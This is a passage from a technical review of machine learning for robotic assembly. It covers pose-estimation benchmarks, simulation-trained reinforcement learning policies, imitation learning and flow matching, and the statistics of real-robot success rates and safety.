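The same competition ended with a test on a real robot, and the order changed. In the image-based second phase, Huang and colleagues' adapted FoundationPose scored 54% and their multi-view system 31%. On the robot, the multi-view system came first and the adapted FoundationPose third. Huang and colleagues explain that picking and placing the parts required less precision than the image test, so missing fewer parts mattered more. The organisers published the ranking but not the success rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

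The competition's organisers obtained the reference poses by fixing a part to the gripper, moving the arm through many positions, and averaging the program's own estimates of how the part sat in the gripper. They then measured how far each estimate was from that average. This method avoids errors in hand-made labels, but it measures only how consistent the estimates are. If a program always estimates that the part is 1 mm too far along the part's axis, the average contains the same error and the score doesn't fall.

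Average precision also uses only the order of the confidence numbers, so halving them all would not change the score. A high score therefore doesn't show that a pose with a confidence of 0.95 is right 95% of the time. An engineer who wants the robot to stop and ask for help below some confidence needs a separate test to choose that limit.

That limit matters because errors differ in their consequences. If the program misses a part, the robot can usually skip it or call somebody, but if the program confidently identifies the wrong part, the robot acts on the mistake. It may pick up a control unit that fits the same bracket but belongs in a different car, mount it properly, and record a success. Or it may grip the unit in the wrong place and drop it. Averaging over thousands of images gives these errors the same weight as any other false detection.

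Fixed images also don't show what happens after the robot estimates a part's pose. *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?* (2025) simulated grasps, which required each object's weight and friction, and BOP's data contains neither. On a real line, the camera also gets knocked, the lens gets dirty, and the supplier changes the surface finish. Drives & Controls, a trade magazine, reports in *‘Breakthrough’ robot can make decisions based on what it sees* that an assembly robot at Britain's Manufacturing Technology Centre detected 99% of parts in trials. At 1,000 parts a day, that would leave ten errors a day. The article does not separate missed parts from misidentified ones.

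BOP also scores objects only, so a good result is no evidence that the same cameras would detect a person.

### Policies that skip the pose

Some developers avoid the problem by never calculating a pose. FLUX-mimic goes straight from images to movements, as does the policy by Wang and colleagues. They argue against a separate pose estimator because a change in lighting or a drift in calibration can cause errors of about a millimetre, and their tasks tolerate between 0.1 mm and 1 mm. Their network condenses the sensor readings into 256 numbers for the policy to act on. The wrist cameras keep supplying new images as the parts approach each other, so the policy can correct an early error without calculating its size.

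Failures are harder to diagnose with an end-to-end policy, because it leaves only images and movements and the engineer has to guess what connected them. A system with an explicit pose records which part it identified, where, and with what confidence. An engineer can compare this record with the real part and work out whether detection, calibration or grasping failed. The Manufacturing Technology Centre's developers advertise this kind of traceability. With an explicit pose, the robot can also apply simple rules, such as refusing any pose outside the tray.

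During training, Wang and colleagues' network also learned to predict the direction from the gripper to the target and whether the parts had engaged. Engineers could record both predictions in operation for an inspector to use. But the direction cannot be compared with a tolerance because it does not include a distance, and the engagement prediction is not an independent check on the network because the same network produces it.

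A factory could also run a pose estimator alongside the policy, only for inspection. The fast system in the table takes 0.7 seconds per image, during which Wang and colleagues' policy makes about ten decisions. The estimator could therefore check the part before the grasp and after the insertion, but not every movement in between. It would catch an upside-down bracket or, if it can tell the variants apart, the wrong control unit. It could not confirm a fit to 0.05 mm, so the factory would still need a gauge, a force measurement or an electrical test for that.

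Policies that take written instructions can also match the words to the wrong part. R6D (2026) tested general vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on requests such as finding the T-shaped bracket closest to a corner. The best model scored 53.7% at marking the object in the flat image and 2.6% at locating it in three dimensions. These models had no robot training, so the result does not apply directly to vision-language-action models. It is still a good reason to check the part number another way when two variants fit the same bracket.

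## Simulation: practising assembly before touching a real part

A policy that learns by trial and error fails many times before it succeeds. On a real robot, each failure takes time, someone has to reset the parts, and the arm may break them or hit a person. *Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier project that needed about 50 hours of training data from real hardware, even with human demonstrations and corrections. A simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and touch, can run a thousand attempts at once without breaking anything. For *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) ran more than five million simulated trials and 500 real ones.

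### The training loop

Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, used it to teach a robot to push an 8 mm peg into a socket with a clearance of 0.5 mm. An attempt lasts ten simulated seconds, divided into 150 steps. Each step has four parts:

1. State: the simulator stores everything about the scene, including the exact poses of the gripper, peg and socket, the contact force and the friction.
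2. Observation: the policy receives only what a real robot could measure or estimate. This includes the gripper's pose and velocity, a noisy force reading, the previous action, and an estimate of the socket's position that is typically wrong by a few millimetres.
3. Action: the policy outputs a target position and a turn about the vertical axis, and an impedance controller pulls the gripper towards that target.
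4. Reward: a formula scores the result.

The aim is to find a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less.

After each batch of attempts, the training program updates the policy's weights. A second network, called the critic, predicts the total reward that should follow from each state. The update makes an action more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, keeps each update small so that one lucky batch cannot undo earlier learning. The critic can use the simulator's full state because the robot will not need the critic when it later runs the policy.

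FORGE's reward rises as the peg approaches its final position. There is a bonus of one point for centring the peg over the hole and another for inserting it. The formula also subtracts points for pushing too hard:

$$r_{\text{force}} = -\beta \max(0,\ \lVert F \rVert - F_{\text{th}})$$

Here $F$ is the contact force, $F_{\text{th}}$ is a threshold, and $\beta$ is 0.2 for the peg. With a threshold of 7.5 newtons, pushing with 12.5 newtons subtracts one point per step, which cancels a bonus. The threshold varies between 5 and 10 newtons during training, and the policy receives it as an input, so an engineer can change it later without retraining.

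The penalty discourages high force but doesn't prevent it. On the real robot, the peak force in the peg trials averaged 12.8 newtons, above every threshold used in training. The controller imposed a firmer limit by keeping the target within a set distance of the gripper, so the software spring could command at most 6.4 to 20 newtons, depending on its settings.

### Simulating a nut and bolt

Calculating contact is the slow part of the simulation. A detailed model of a nut and bolt may have tens of thousands of surface triangles, and a simple program can find about a million points of contact between the two parts. Before 2022, the best general-purpose simulators simulated one nut and bolt at a twentieth of real speed.

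Factory stores the distance to the nearest surface for a grid of points around each part, with negative numbers inside the part. If a point on the bolt has a negative distance to the nut, the two overlap, and the program pushes them apart in the direction in which the distance increases. It then replaces thousands of small contact forces with a few that have the same total push and twist. With this method, Narang and colleagues simulated 1,000 nuts and bolts in real time on one graphics processor. They trained and tested their policies only in simulation, so Factory gives no success rate for real robots. They found that the simulated contact forces agreed well with published measurements.

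### Where simulation and reality part ways

Wang and colleagues, who developed PACE, a policy that uses two wrist cameras, distinguish three gaps between simulation and reality. Rendered images differ from camera images, simulated force readings differ from those of a real sensor, and the same action can move real parts differently from simulated ones. The last gap matters a great deal for insertion because friction partly determines whether a peg slides, slips in the gripper or wedges. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that parts that never entered the socket failed almost always because they slipped in the gripper, while those that stopped partway in had almost always wedged.

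An engineer can measure the real robot and parts and tune the simulator to match, but may have to repeat this for every new part. The alternative is to vary the physical parameters at random, so the policy has to work across a whole range of them. If $\Psi$ stands for friction, controller stiffness and the other varied properties, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}\left[J(\pi, \Psi)\right]$$

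FORGE varies the peg's friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.0 and the controller's stiffness over a twofold range. It also discards up to 5 newtons of commanded force to imitate friction in the robot's joints. As the peg's friction rises across its range, the tilt at which the peg can wedge falls from 6.7 to 3.4 degrees, by Whitney's formula. An oily peg with a coefficient of 0.1 lies outside the range, so the training doesn't show how the policy would handle it. Training also maximises the average score, which can be high even if the policy fails badly in a rare combination of conditions.

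Training with random variation did not clearly raise success rates on the real robot. In 45 trials each, FORGE inserted the peg 84% of the time and a version trained without the variation did so 91% of the time, a difference that could be chance. On gears, FORGE succeeded 98% of the time and the other version 87%. The benefit was clearer when Noseworthy and colleagues changed the controller's stiffness after training, because FORGE kept success high and average forces low across the changes.

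The force penalty affected success more. Without it, the success rate for pegs fell to between 64% and 71%, depending on the controller's stiffness, and nuts always slipped out of the gripper. Noseworthy and colleagues also retrained IndustReal, which uses neither force readings nor a force penalty. It inserted the peg in 82% of real trials, almost as often as FORGE, but its peak force averaged 21.2 newtons, compared with 12.8 for FORGE.

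IndustReal also shows that simulated forces may be a poor guide to real ones. In simulation, its controller was so soft that it applied at most 3 newtons. On the real robot, the original developers used stiffer settings that allowed 15 newtons or more.

Another of IndustReal's remedies can increase force. Friction makes a real arm stop short of its target, so the program adds each new movement to the previous target instead of the arm's current position. The target moves ahead until the arm follows, which reduced the error in free movement to about 2 mm. But if the peg is stuck, the target keeps moving away and the software spring pulls harder. Tang, Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version that limits this build-up.

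### Teachers with full information

In simulation, a policy can receive the exact pose of every part and learns quickly that way, but a real robot has to rely on estimates. When Wang and colleagues tested a policy trained on exact poses, it succeeded in 96.4% of simulated attempts but only 77.5% of real ones, where a camera system supplied the poses.

Many developers therefore use the well-informed policy as a teacher. A student policy receives only sensor readings and learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. Training on recordings of the teacher is often not enough, because the student's small errors lead it into situations that the teacher never encountered. The training program can instead let the student act, calculate what the teacher would have done in each situation, and train the student on those actions.

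AutoMate uses the same two techniques to combine many narrow policies into one. It built a set of 100 two-part assemblies and trained a specialist policy for each. To generate examples, it had the simulated robot pull assembled parts apart, then reversed the path. The reward included points for staying close to one of these reversed paths. Average simulated success across the 100 assemblies was 81.5%, compared with 38.5% for IndustReal's method. Thin plugs and sockets with small contact surfaces or stepped interiors were the hardest.

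A single student then learned from 20 of the specialists, with a numerical description of each part's shape as an extra input. Copying the specialists brought its success rate to 28.8%, and training on their answers raised it to 31.1%. The rate reached 80.4% after further training with reinforcement learning, which began with many parts already partly inserted and gradually removed these easier starts.

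In PACE, the teacher instead performs 300 simulated attempts at each task, and a network learns to condense the images and force readings from them. As part of its training, the network uses changes in this data to predict how the robot's joints moved. Joint angles mean the same thing in simulation and on the real arm, whereas lighting and constant sensor errors carry little information about joint movement. The network therefore learns to ignore much of what differs between the two. Without this step, average success fell by 4.7 percentage points in simulation and by 27.5 points on the real robot, from 93.3% to 65.8%.

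### Simulated and real success, side by side

The policies in the table were trained without data from the real robot. The CoRMA policy comes from *CoRMA*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), a different team from PACE's. They also trained their own copy of FORGE and ran both policies on a robot arm called Marvin.

| Policy and task | Simulated success | Real success | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
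| IndustReal, pegs | 88.6% | 76.7% | 60 |
| IndustReal, gears | 82.0% | 92.5% | 40 |
| AutoMate, one policy for 20 assemblies | 80.4% | 84.5% | 200 |
| PACE, average of four tasks | 96.0% | 93.3% | 120 |
| CoRMA, peg | 60.0% | 50.0% | 22 |
| CoRMA, gear | 92.5% | 65.0% | 20 |
| CoRMA, nut | 91.3% | 59.3% | 27 |
| FORGE on Marvin, peg | 98.8% | 12.5% | 24 |
| FORGE on Marvin, gear | 100% | 25.0% | 20 |
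| FORGE on Marvin, nut | 67.5% | 0% | 20 |

On real parts, AutoMate's specialists succeeded in 86.5% of 200 trials across 20 assemblies. This is higher than their rate in simulation, but the two tests had different starting positions and errors, so the difference doesn't show that real assembly is easier. PACE's results slightly understate the gap between simulation and reality, because the simulated figure averages three training runs, while the real robot used the run that did best in simulation.

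FORGE's results are the most puzzling. In its developers' trials on a Franka arm, it succeeded with 84% of pegs, 98% of gears and 69% of nuts. On Marvin, the same method nearly always failed. Marvin has different joints and needs an extra program to convert the policy's targets into joint angles. Wang, Wen and colleagues also added an error of about 3 mm to the target position, and Noseworthy and colleagues had already found that performance declined when this error exceeded 2.5 mm. Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributed. The most likely explanation is that these success rates depend on the whole robot cell, and that a buyer can't assume they will hold for another arm.

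In simulation, FORGE was far better than CoRMA at inserting the peg, but on the real arm CoRMA was better at all three tasks. The samples are small, and CoRMA's developers ran the comparison, but the reversal on the peg is too large to dismiss as chance. An engineer who chose by success in simulation would have picked the worse policy for that arm.

### Adapting without retraining

FORGE can adjust its force threshold between attempts at a snap fit, where the necessary force may be unknown. The robot starts with a threshold of 7.5 newtons and raises it by 5 newtons after each attempt that the policy does not classify as a success. With a buckle that needed 15 newtons, the parts snapped together in all ten tests, nine times on the third attempt. In the other test they snapped together on the second attempt, when the threshold was 12.5 newtons, so the policy must have exceeded it. The procedure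 responds to every failure by allowing more force. If the real cause were a wrong part or a finger in the way, pushing harder would be the worst response, so a factory would need a fixed upper limit on the force.

CoRMA adapts during the attempt. It builds on Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method developed for walking robots, and works as follows:

1. In simulation, a teacher policy receives six extra numbers that describe the contact. They represent whether contact has begun, whether the part is pressing sideways, whether it is sliding along a guiding surface, the direction of contact along two axes, and how close it is to jamming.
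2. The teacher practises, and the program records its recent forces, positions and actions together with the six numbers.
3. A second network, the adapter, learns to estimate the six numbers from that recent history. It also learns to group together histories of the same kind of contact, such as sliding or jamming, even if they come from different tasks.
4. The developers freeze the adapter and train the policy further, with the adapter's estimates in place of the true numbers.
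5. On the real robot, the adapter reads the latest history at each step and updates its estimates, and the policy chooses its next movement accordingly.

The history of force readings matters because a single reading can fit several situations. A sideways force of 5 newtons might come from a peg sliding into place or from one that has just stuck, and the preceding readings can help tell the two apart. CoRMA's weights do not change on the real robot, so it adapts only within a single motion.

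In simulation, the estimates accounted for about 88% of the variation in the true values. Nobody could check them on the real arm, because the true values there are unknown. The jamming estimate is therefore useful for choosing movements but is a poor basis for a safety stop. Wang, Wen and colleagues also tested CoRMA only on the kinds of task it had trained on, and without a camera.

### Rewards that miss the point

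Reinforcement learning maximises the reward formula it is given, even if that formula describes the job badly. IndustReal compared several ways of scoring a peg's position. The simplest measured the distance between points along the peg's axis and their target positions. For a rectangular peg, this score stays the same however the peg turns about its axis, so the policy gets no reward for lining up the corners with the hole. Average success across round and rectangular pegs was 15.4%. A score based on the peg's whole surface raised it to 88.6%. IndustReal could detect the problem because it measured completed insertions separately from the reward.

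A policy may also exploit faults in the simulator. Simulated parts can overlap slightly, so a policy may earn reward by pushing a peg partly through a wall. Tang, Lin and colleagues discarded attempts with more than 1 mm of overlap and reduced the reward for smaller overlaps. Success rose from below 40% to about 85%. This is good evidence that false contact harms learning. It is weaker evidence that the policy was exploiting the overlap, because the policy trained without these corrections did badly even when every overlapping insertion counted as a success.

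Abuibaid and colleagues' reward gives 500 points for inserting the peg and, as the formula is written, 50 points for every step at which the peg is aligned. If an attempt ended as soon as the peg was in, a policy could score more by holding the peg over the hole for eleven steps, less than a second, than by inserting it. Their policy did learn to insert the peg, so this only illustrates how easily a sensible-looking reward can favour the wrong behaviour.

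None of these rewards takes account of where people are, so a policy can maximise one and still be dangerous. For people nearby, this omission matters more than the loopholes. The formula that Abuibaid and colleagues use subtracts a very small amount for speed, but the deduction is the same whether the arm is moving towards a person or an empty bench.

### What simulated trials can establish

Simulation is very good for comparing designs on equal terms. AutoMate tested each specialist 5,000 times in simulation, so a measured success rate of 80% has a statistical uncertainty of about one percentage point either way, whereas FORGE's five successes in 20 real gear trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 47%. But AutoMate's precise figure describes performance in the simulator, and if the simulator's friction model is wrong, running more trials won't correct it.

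Developers can also test conditions that would be rare or destructive in a workshop. Tang, Lin and colleagues doubled the range of gear positions used in training, and success fell from 82% to about 68%. Developers can have a policy ram a simulated socket thousands of times while they look for the conditions that produce the highest forces. Any dangerous movement they find is worth investigating on the real machine, but finding none reassures them only about the conditions they modelled.

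Simulations leave out even ordinary details. Noseworthy and colleagues trained a policy to fit a large gear next to one other gear, then used it in a gearbox where the large gear had to mesh with three others. Three of the five assembly attempts succeeded, and both failures occurred at that gear.

AutoMate's standard simulated scene contains a robot, a plug and a socket, but no person. An engineer could add one, but would first have to think of the hazard, then model how people move and how a hand gives way under pressure. In a similar but informal test of IndustReal on the real robot, someone deliberately disturbed the arm as it fitted a gear. The policy recovered and carried on with the task, which is useful after a bump but would be dangerous if the person's hand were caught under the gear.

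## Trials on real robots: learning from demonstration and from practice

A policy trained on a real robot learns from real friction, camera images and cable stiffness, so it does not have to transfer from simulation to reality. However, each attempt takes several seconds and a person has to watch. Both imitation learning and reinforcement learning work on real robots, though in reinforcement learning a person usually takes over when the robot's practice goes wrong. Developers then test the finished policy, often in no more than 10 to 100 trials per task.

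### Copying a demonstration

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which treats every moment of a demonstration as a worked example: the sensors read this, and the person did that. Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, used it to plug car wiring connectors into their sockets. An operator steered the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the hand pushes and twists in six directions. Twenty times a second, the computer recorded a greyscale image from a fixed camera and the forces at the wrist. The network learned to predict the next push and twist by minimising the squared error

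$$\sum_t \lVert f_\theta(o_t) - w_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $o_t$ stands for the recent images and forces, $w_{t+1}$ for the forces and twists that came next in the demonstration, and $\theta$ for the network's weights. The network never received the socket's position. The starting position varied over a range of up to 20 mm, about ten times what rule-based search programs usually handle.

When people respond to the same readings in different ways, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their responses, which may be something nobody did. Kernbach and colleagues' demonstrations included a small wiggle that reduces friction. The latest readings weren't enough to distinguish one half of the wiggle from the other, so a network that received only those readings averaged left and right into no movement. The robot often touched the socket and then stood still until time ran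 out. When the network received the last ten readings, the robot reproduced the wiggle and succeeded more often.

Small errors can also build up, as they do when a student policy copies a teacher in simulation. To reduce this, many developers have the network predict several steps at once, but in these trials predicting ten steps worked about as well as predicting one.

The prediction error was a poor guide to success. Among four designs for processing the force readings, the one with the lowest error inserted the connector in 80% of trials, while one with a slightly higher error succeeded in 96.7%. Kernbach and colleagues suspect that the average hides rare but critical moments, such as jamming. A rare violent movement would be just as easy to miss in the average.

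Chance in training also affected the results. The researchers trained each network three times from different random starting weights. With one image-processing network, the success rate averaged 76.7%, but its standard deviation across the three runs was 40 percentage points. New trials are therefore needed even after retraining on the same demonstrations.

### How much a perfect score proves

With 300 demonstrations, which took 68 minutes to record, the robot inserted a car-door connector in 90 out of 90 trials. Kernbach and colleagues warn that the robot might have failed in some trials if they had run more.

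Suppose the policy really fails with probability $p$, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The last column of the table applies each bound to a production line that handles one part a minute.

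| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per hour at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 16 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 8 |
| 90 | 3.3% | 2 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.06 |

Twenty successes in twenty trials are thus compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. The true rate may be far lower, but twenty trials are too few to confirm that. The 90 trials with the door connector tested three separately trained networks, 30 times each. A factory would install only one of them, and 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

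On a production line running at one part a minute, a robot with a 95% success rate fails on average three times an hour, or 24 times in an eight-hour shift. If a person has to clear each failure by hand, somebody reaches into the robot's working area 24 times a shift. This is one of the more direct ways the success rate affects the risk to people. To show with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than once per shift on average, the developer would need about 1,440 trials without a failure, which is three full shifts.

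The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble production. A thousand successes with clean connectors would be weak evidence about oily ones.

Kernbach and colleagues' policy had an average success rate of 92.8% across the five connectors they tried. They say that industry needs rates close to 100%, and they treat the policy as a starting point for reinforcement learning. They also defined success generously, counting an insertion at about 80% of the full depth because the gripper's fingers would hit the car door at that point. The robot didn't close the latch or check the electrical contact, so 92.8% isn't the share of connectors that would have worked in a car.

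### Flow matching: making a movement out of noise

Suppose demonstrators steer a part past an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A policy trained on squared error may learn the average and steer straight into the obstacle. Flow matching, the noise-removing method behind FLUX-mimic, avoids this by generating one complete movement that resembles the demonstrations. Training blends a demonstrated movement $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $t$ to give $x_t$, and the network learns the direction $\epsilon - x$. If $o$ stands for the current observations and $u_\theta$ for the network's prediction, training reduces the error

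$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (\epsilon - x) \rVert^2$$

To produce a movement, the program starts with pure noise at $t = 1$ and takes $K$ small steps in the opposite direction, towards $t = 0$:

$$x_{t-1/K} = x_t - \frac{1}{K}\,u_\theta(x_t, t, o)$$

This is also a squared error, so the averaging problem returns, but only in the early steps. Suppose passing on the left is $-1$, passing on the right is $+1$, and the noise starts at 0.6. The early steps head towards 0, the average. As the noise shrinks, a value above 0 becomes much more likely to have come from $+1$, so the predicted direction changes and the movement ends at $+1$. If the noise had started at $-0.6$, the movement would have ended at $-1$.

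The robot can therefore respond to the same scene in different ways, depending on the random noise. Testers who try each starting position once may see the robot pass on the left and never learn that it sometimes passes on the right, where a person may be standing.

### Four car-industry jobs

Chisari and colleagues combined flow matching with a video model in FLUX-mimic, which has two networks. The larger one, the video network, had already been trained on millions of hours of general video and on recordings of the industrial jobs. In operation, it performs only one step of noise removal instead of generating a whole video of the future. The smaller network, the action expert, turns the internal features from that step into movements.

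Predicting video still helped. A version trained without the video part of the error placed soft foam covers into slots in 13 out of 20 attempts, compared with 20 out of 20 for the version trained with it. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The main trials covered four jobs from car manufacturing: mounting a control unit on a bracket, inserting a control unit component into a rigid fixture, placing foam covers, and clipping a cable to a door panel. Franka arms with dexterous hands did all four, and Trossen arms with two-finger grippers did the first two. The team compared FLUX-mimic with π0.5, which they retrained on the same jobs, and with smaller flow-matching policies that each learned one job.

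| Job | FLUX-mimic | One-job policy | π0.5 | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: control unit on bracket | 85% | 50% | 0% | 20 |
| Hands: control unit in fixture | 85% | 35% | 30% | 20 |
| Hands: foam covers | 100% | 70% | 75% | 20 |
| Hands: cable | 61.1% | 55.6% | 5.6% | 18 |
| Hands: average | 82.8% | 52.6% | 27.6% | |
| Grippers: control unit on bracket | 50% | not tested | 60% | 20 |
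| Grippers: control unit in fixture | 70% | not tested | 60% | 20 |
| Grippers: average | 60% | not tested | 60% | |

With so few trials, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. FLUX-mimic clipped the cable 11 times out of 18 and the one-job policy 10 times. On the gripper platform, FLUX-mimic was two successes behind on one job and two ahead on the other. The results with hands are more convincing, particularly for the fixture, where FLUX-mimic succeeded 17 times and its rivals seven and six times. Still, 17 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 62% to 97%.

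π0.5's much better results with grippers suggest that the choice of hand affected the comparison. Chisari and colleagues think its earlier training, mostly on robots with grippers, may explain the difference. Their advantage over π0.5 therefore may not apply to a factory that uses grippers.

They also measured how success with the foam covers depends on the hours of demonstration, with 40 trials for each policy. After one hour, FLUX-mimic succeeded 45% of the time, the one-job policy 7.5% and π0.5 2.5%. FLUX-mimic reached 77.5% after two hours and 95% after eight. With all 32 hours it scored 92.5%, compared with 70% for the one-job policy and 82.5% for π0.5. The drop from 95% to 92.5% is a difference of one trial, so extra demonstrations probably stopped helping FLUX-mimic after about eight hours.

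These figures probably understate slightly how much demonstration the method would need for a new part. The video network had already been trained on recordings of all four jobs, including the one with the foam covers, before FLUX-mimic's first hour of demonstrations. π0.5's original training included no industrial tasks, as far as its developers have reported. A factory could also film its own workers in advance, but it would have to include that effort in the total.

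The team ran the trials in a dedicated cell with uniform lighting and background. They deliberately varied the position and orientation of the parts and tried to keep everything else the same. These controls are the right way to compare policies, but they exclude much of the variation found on a factory floor.

All 26 authors work for Mimic Robotics, the company that develops FLUX-mimic, or for BMW, a potential customer. They don't report blinding the operators to which policy was running. To their credit, they do report the tie on the second platform and their model's loss on one job there. Trials by an independent team would now be more informative than another hundred trials in the same cell.

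### One demonstration, or 1,700 hours of them

How many demonstrations a robot needs depends partly on how much of the job it has to learn. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught a robot 1,000 everyday tasks with a single demonstration each, in under 24 hours of demonstration time. Their method, MT3, doesn't train a network to produce movements. It works like this:

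1. The program searches its stored demonstrations for the one whose written description and object shape best match the new situation.
2. It estimates the object's pose and moves the gripper to the same position relative to the object as in the demonstration.
3. It replays the recorded velocities of the gripper.

In controlled comparisons, MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than every other method with 50, including behavioural cloning. But the other methods improved faster as they were given more demonstrations, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect a single network that learns the whole movement to overtake MT3 eventually.

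The replay is the weak point for assembly because it carries over every error in the estimated pose and assumes that the part sits in the gripper exactly as it did in the demonstration. A tight peg would need a compliant wrist to absorb the misalignment. Since the replay follows the recording, the program also doesn't change its plan if a hand gets between the gripper and the part. The large-scale evaluation had 2,200 trials, or about two per task. This is good evidence that the method copes with variety, but two trials are too few to show how reliably the robot does any one task.

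At the other extreme, a policy called a large behaviour model first learns from demonstrations of hundreds of tasks and then trains further on one. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025; published in *Science Robotics* in 2026), by Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, tested whether the benefit of the first stage justifies the effort. The models learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, and the team ran 1,800 trials on real robots. Most of the tasks were kitchen tasks, but one was fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle.

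Averaged over the tasks, the pretrained models did better than policies trained from scratch on one task. For setting a breakfast table, a pretrained model that then trained on 15% of the available demonstrations did better than a policy trained from scratch on all of them. This agrees with the result for the foam covers, and it comes from a more careful experiment:

- The people who ran the trials didn't know which policy was in control.
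- Every policy faced the same starting arrangement, in random order. The operator matched the real scene to a transparent picture of the intended one.
- Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition, and the team tested whether the differences were larger than chance would explain.

Other people then checked about 27% of the trial records and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those. Human scoring error is therefore about as large as the failure rates a factory would want to measure. After the trials, the team also discovered a mistake in how their program had scaled some of the training data. They didn't repeat the real trials because of the cost, but a smaller test in simulation suggested that the mistake made little difference in ordinary conditions.

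Barreiros and colleagues deliberately chose tasks hard enough to bring success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. They point out that anyone can raise or lower the absolute rate by making the starting positions easier or harder. The same is true of the 85% for FLUX-mimic. To interpret such a figure, a buyer needs to know how much the parts' starting positions varied between trials and who chose that range.

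### Practice with a person at the controls

A policy that only imitates has no way of finding out that a different movement would have worked better. Reinforcement learning can discover this, but on a real robot it needs help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, which later teams have used as a starting point or a rival. Training goes as follows:

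1. An operator steers the robot to produce examples of success and failure, and a network learns to tell them apart in camera images.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 complete demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. It earns a reward of 1 if the first network classifies the job as complete, and 0 otherwise.
4. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse for a moment, then lets go.
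5. The program keeps updating the policy while the robot works.

The training loop resembles the one in simulation, but the critic is different. It estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and learns by moving each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy would take there, and $\gamma$ is the same discount on later rewards as in simulation. The value of a success spreads backwards in this way, from the final push to the movements that led up to it. Since $a$ can be anybody's action, the critic can learn from old attempts and from the operator's corrections as well as from what the policy is doing now. HIL-SERL stores the operator's actions in two memories and the policy's own actions in only one. Each update draws equally from both memories, so human actions count for more.

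HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial after one to two and a half hours of practice on most tasks and six hours on fitting a timing belt. Each task had 100 trials, except assembling a whole shelf, which had ten. Policies trained by imitation, with the same amount of human help, succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. Without human corrections, even with 200 demonstrations, the robot inserted a memory card in only 48% of trials and never managed to assemble a car dashboard.

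One hundred successes put the failure rate below about 3% in Luo and colleagues' laboratory. Other laboratories found it harder to get the same results. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) reports 65% success for HIL-SERL after three hours of training on an industrial connector with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. The researchers were testing a rival method, but the gap is another reason not to assume that a success rate measured in one robot cell will hold in another.

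In SHaRe-RL, an engineer scripts the approach, the rough alignment and the movements after contact. The policy learns only the insertion itself, in which it can shift the connector in two directions and turn it about one axis. After three hours and with the same kind of human help, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 14%. A version that learned by imitation alone had an 80% success rate.

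The robot also became fast, taking 3.5 seconds per insertion, a second less than a skilled operator steering it by hand. HIL-SERL's policies took an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 for policies trained by imitation. This follows from the discount $\gamma$, which gives a higher score for finishing sooner. If all of HIL-SERL's gain came from moving faster along the same path, the arm would carry about three times as much kinetic energy. Some of the gain must have come from hesitating less, but as a policy keeps improving its score, the arm may well hit people harder if it strikes them.

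Stranghöner and colleagues limited the force separately. In each direction, the largest force that the policy can command is

$$F_{\text{lim}} = \alpha(|F|)\,F_{\max}$$

Here $F$ is the measured contact force, $F_{\max}$ is 30 newtons, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 as the contact force grows. The arm can use all 30 newtons in free air, but once it touches something, the limit shrinks until it settles at 5 newtons. In 20 tests, the team commanded a push of 20 newtons against a rigid stop, and the measured force settled to within 1 newton of the target after 0.3 seconds on average. The limit is therefore good at preventing a long, hard push but less helpful against a blow, which may end before the force settles.

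Both systems use cameras, which can lead a policy to rely on incidental details of the training scene. Kowalski, Li and Lee (2026), in *VE2VF*, tried to get the benefits of vision in training without depending on it afterwards. A teacher policy with two wrist cameras practised three insertion tasks for 40 minutes. A student policy without cameras then practised for ten minutes, while extra training terms kept its actions and its critic's estimates close to the teacher's. The student's only inputs were the gripper's position and speed, the forces at the wrist, and the socket's pose, which someone had recorded by guiding the arm to the socket by hand.

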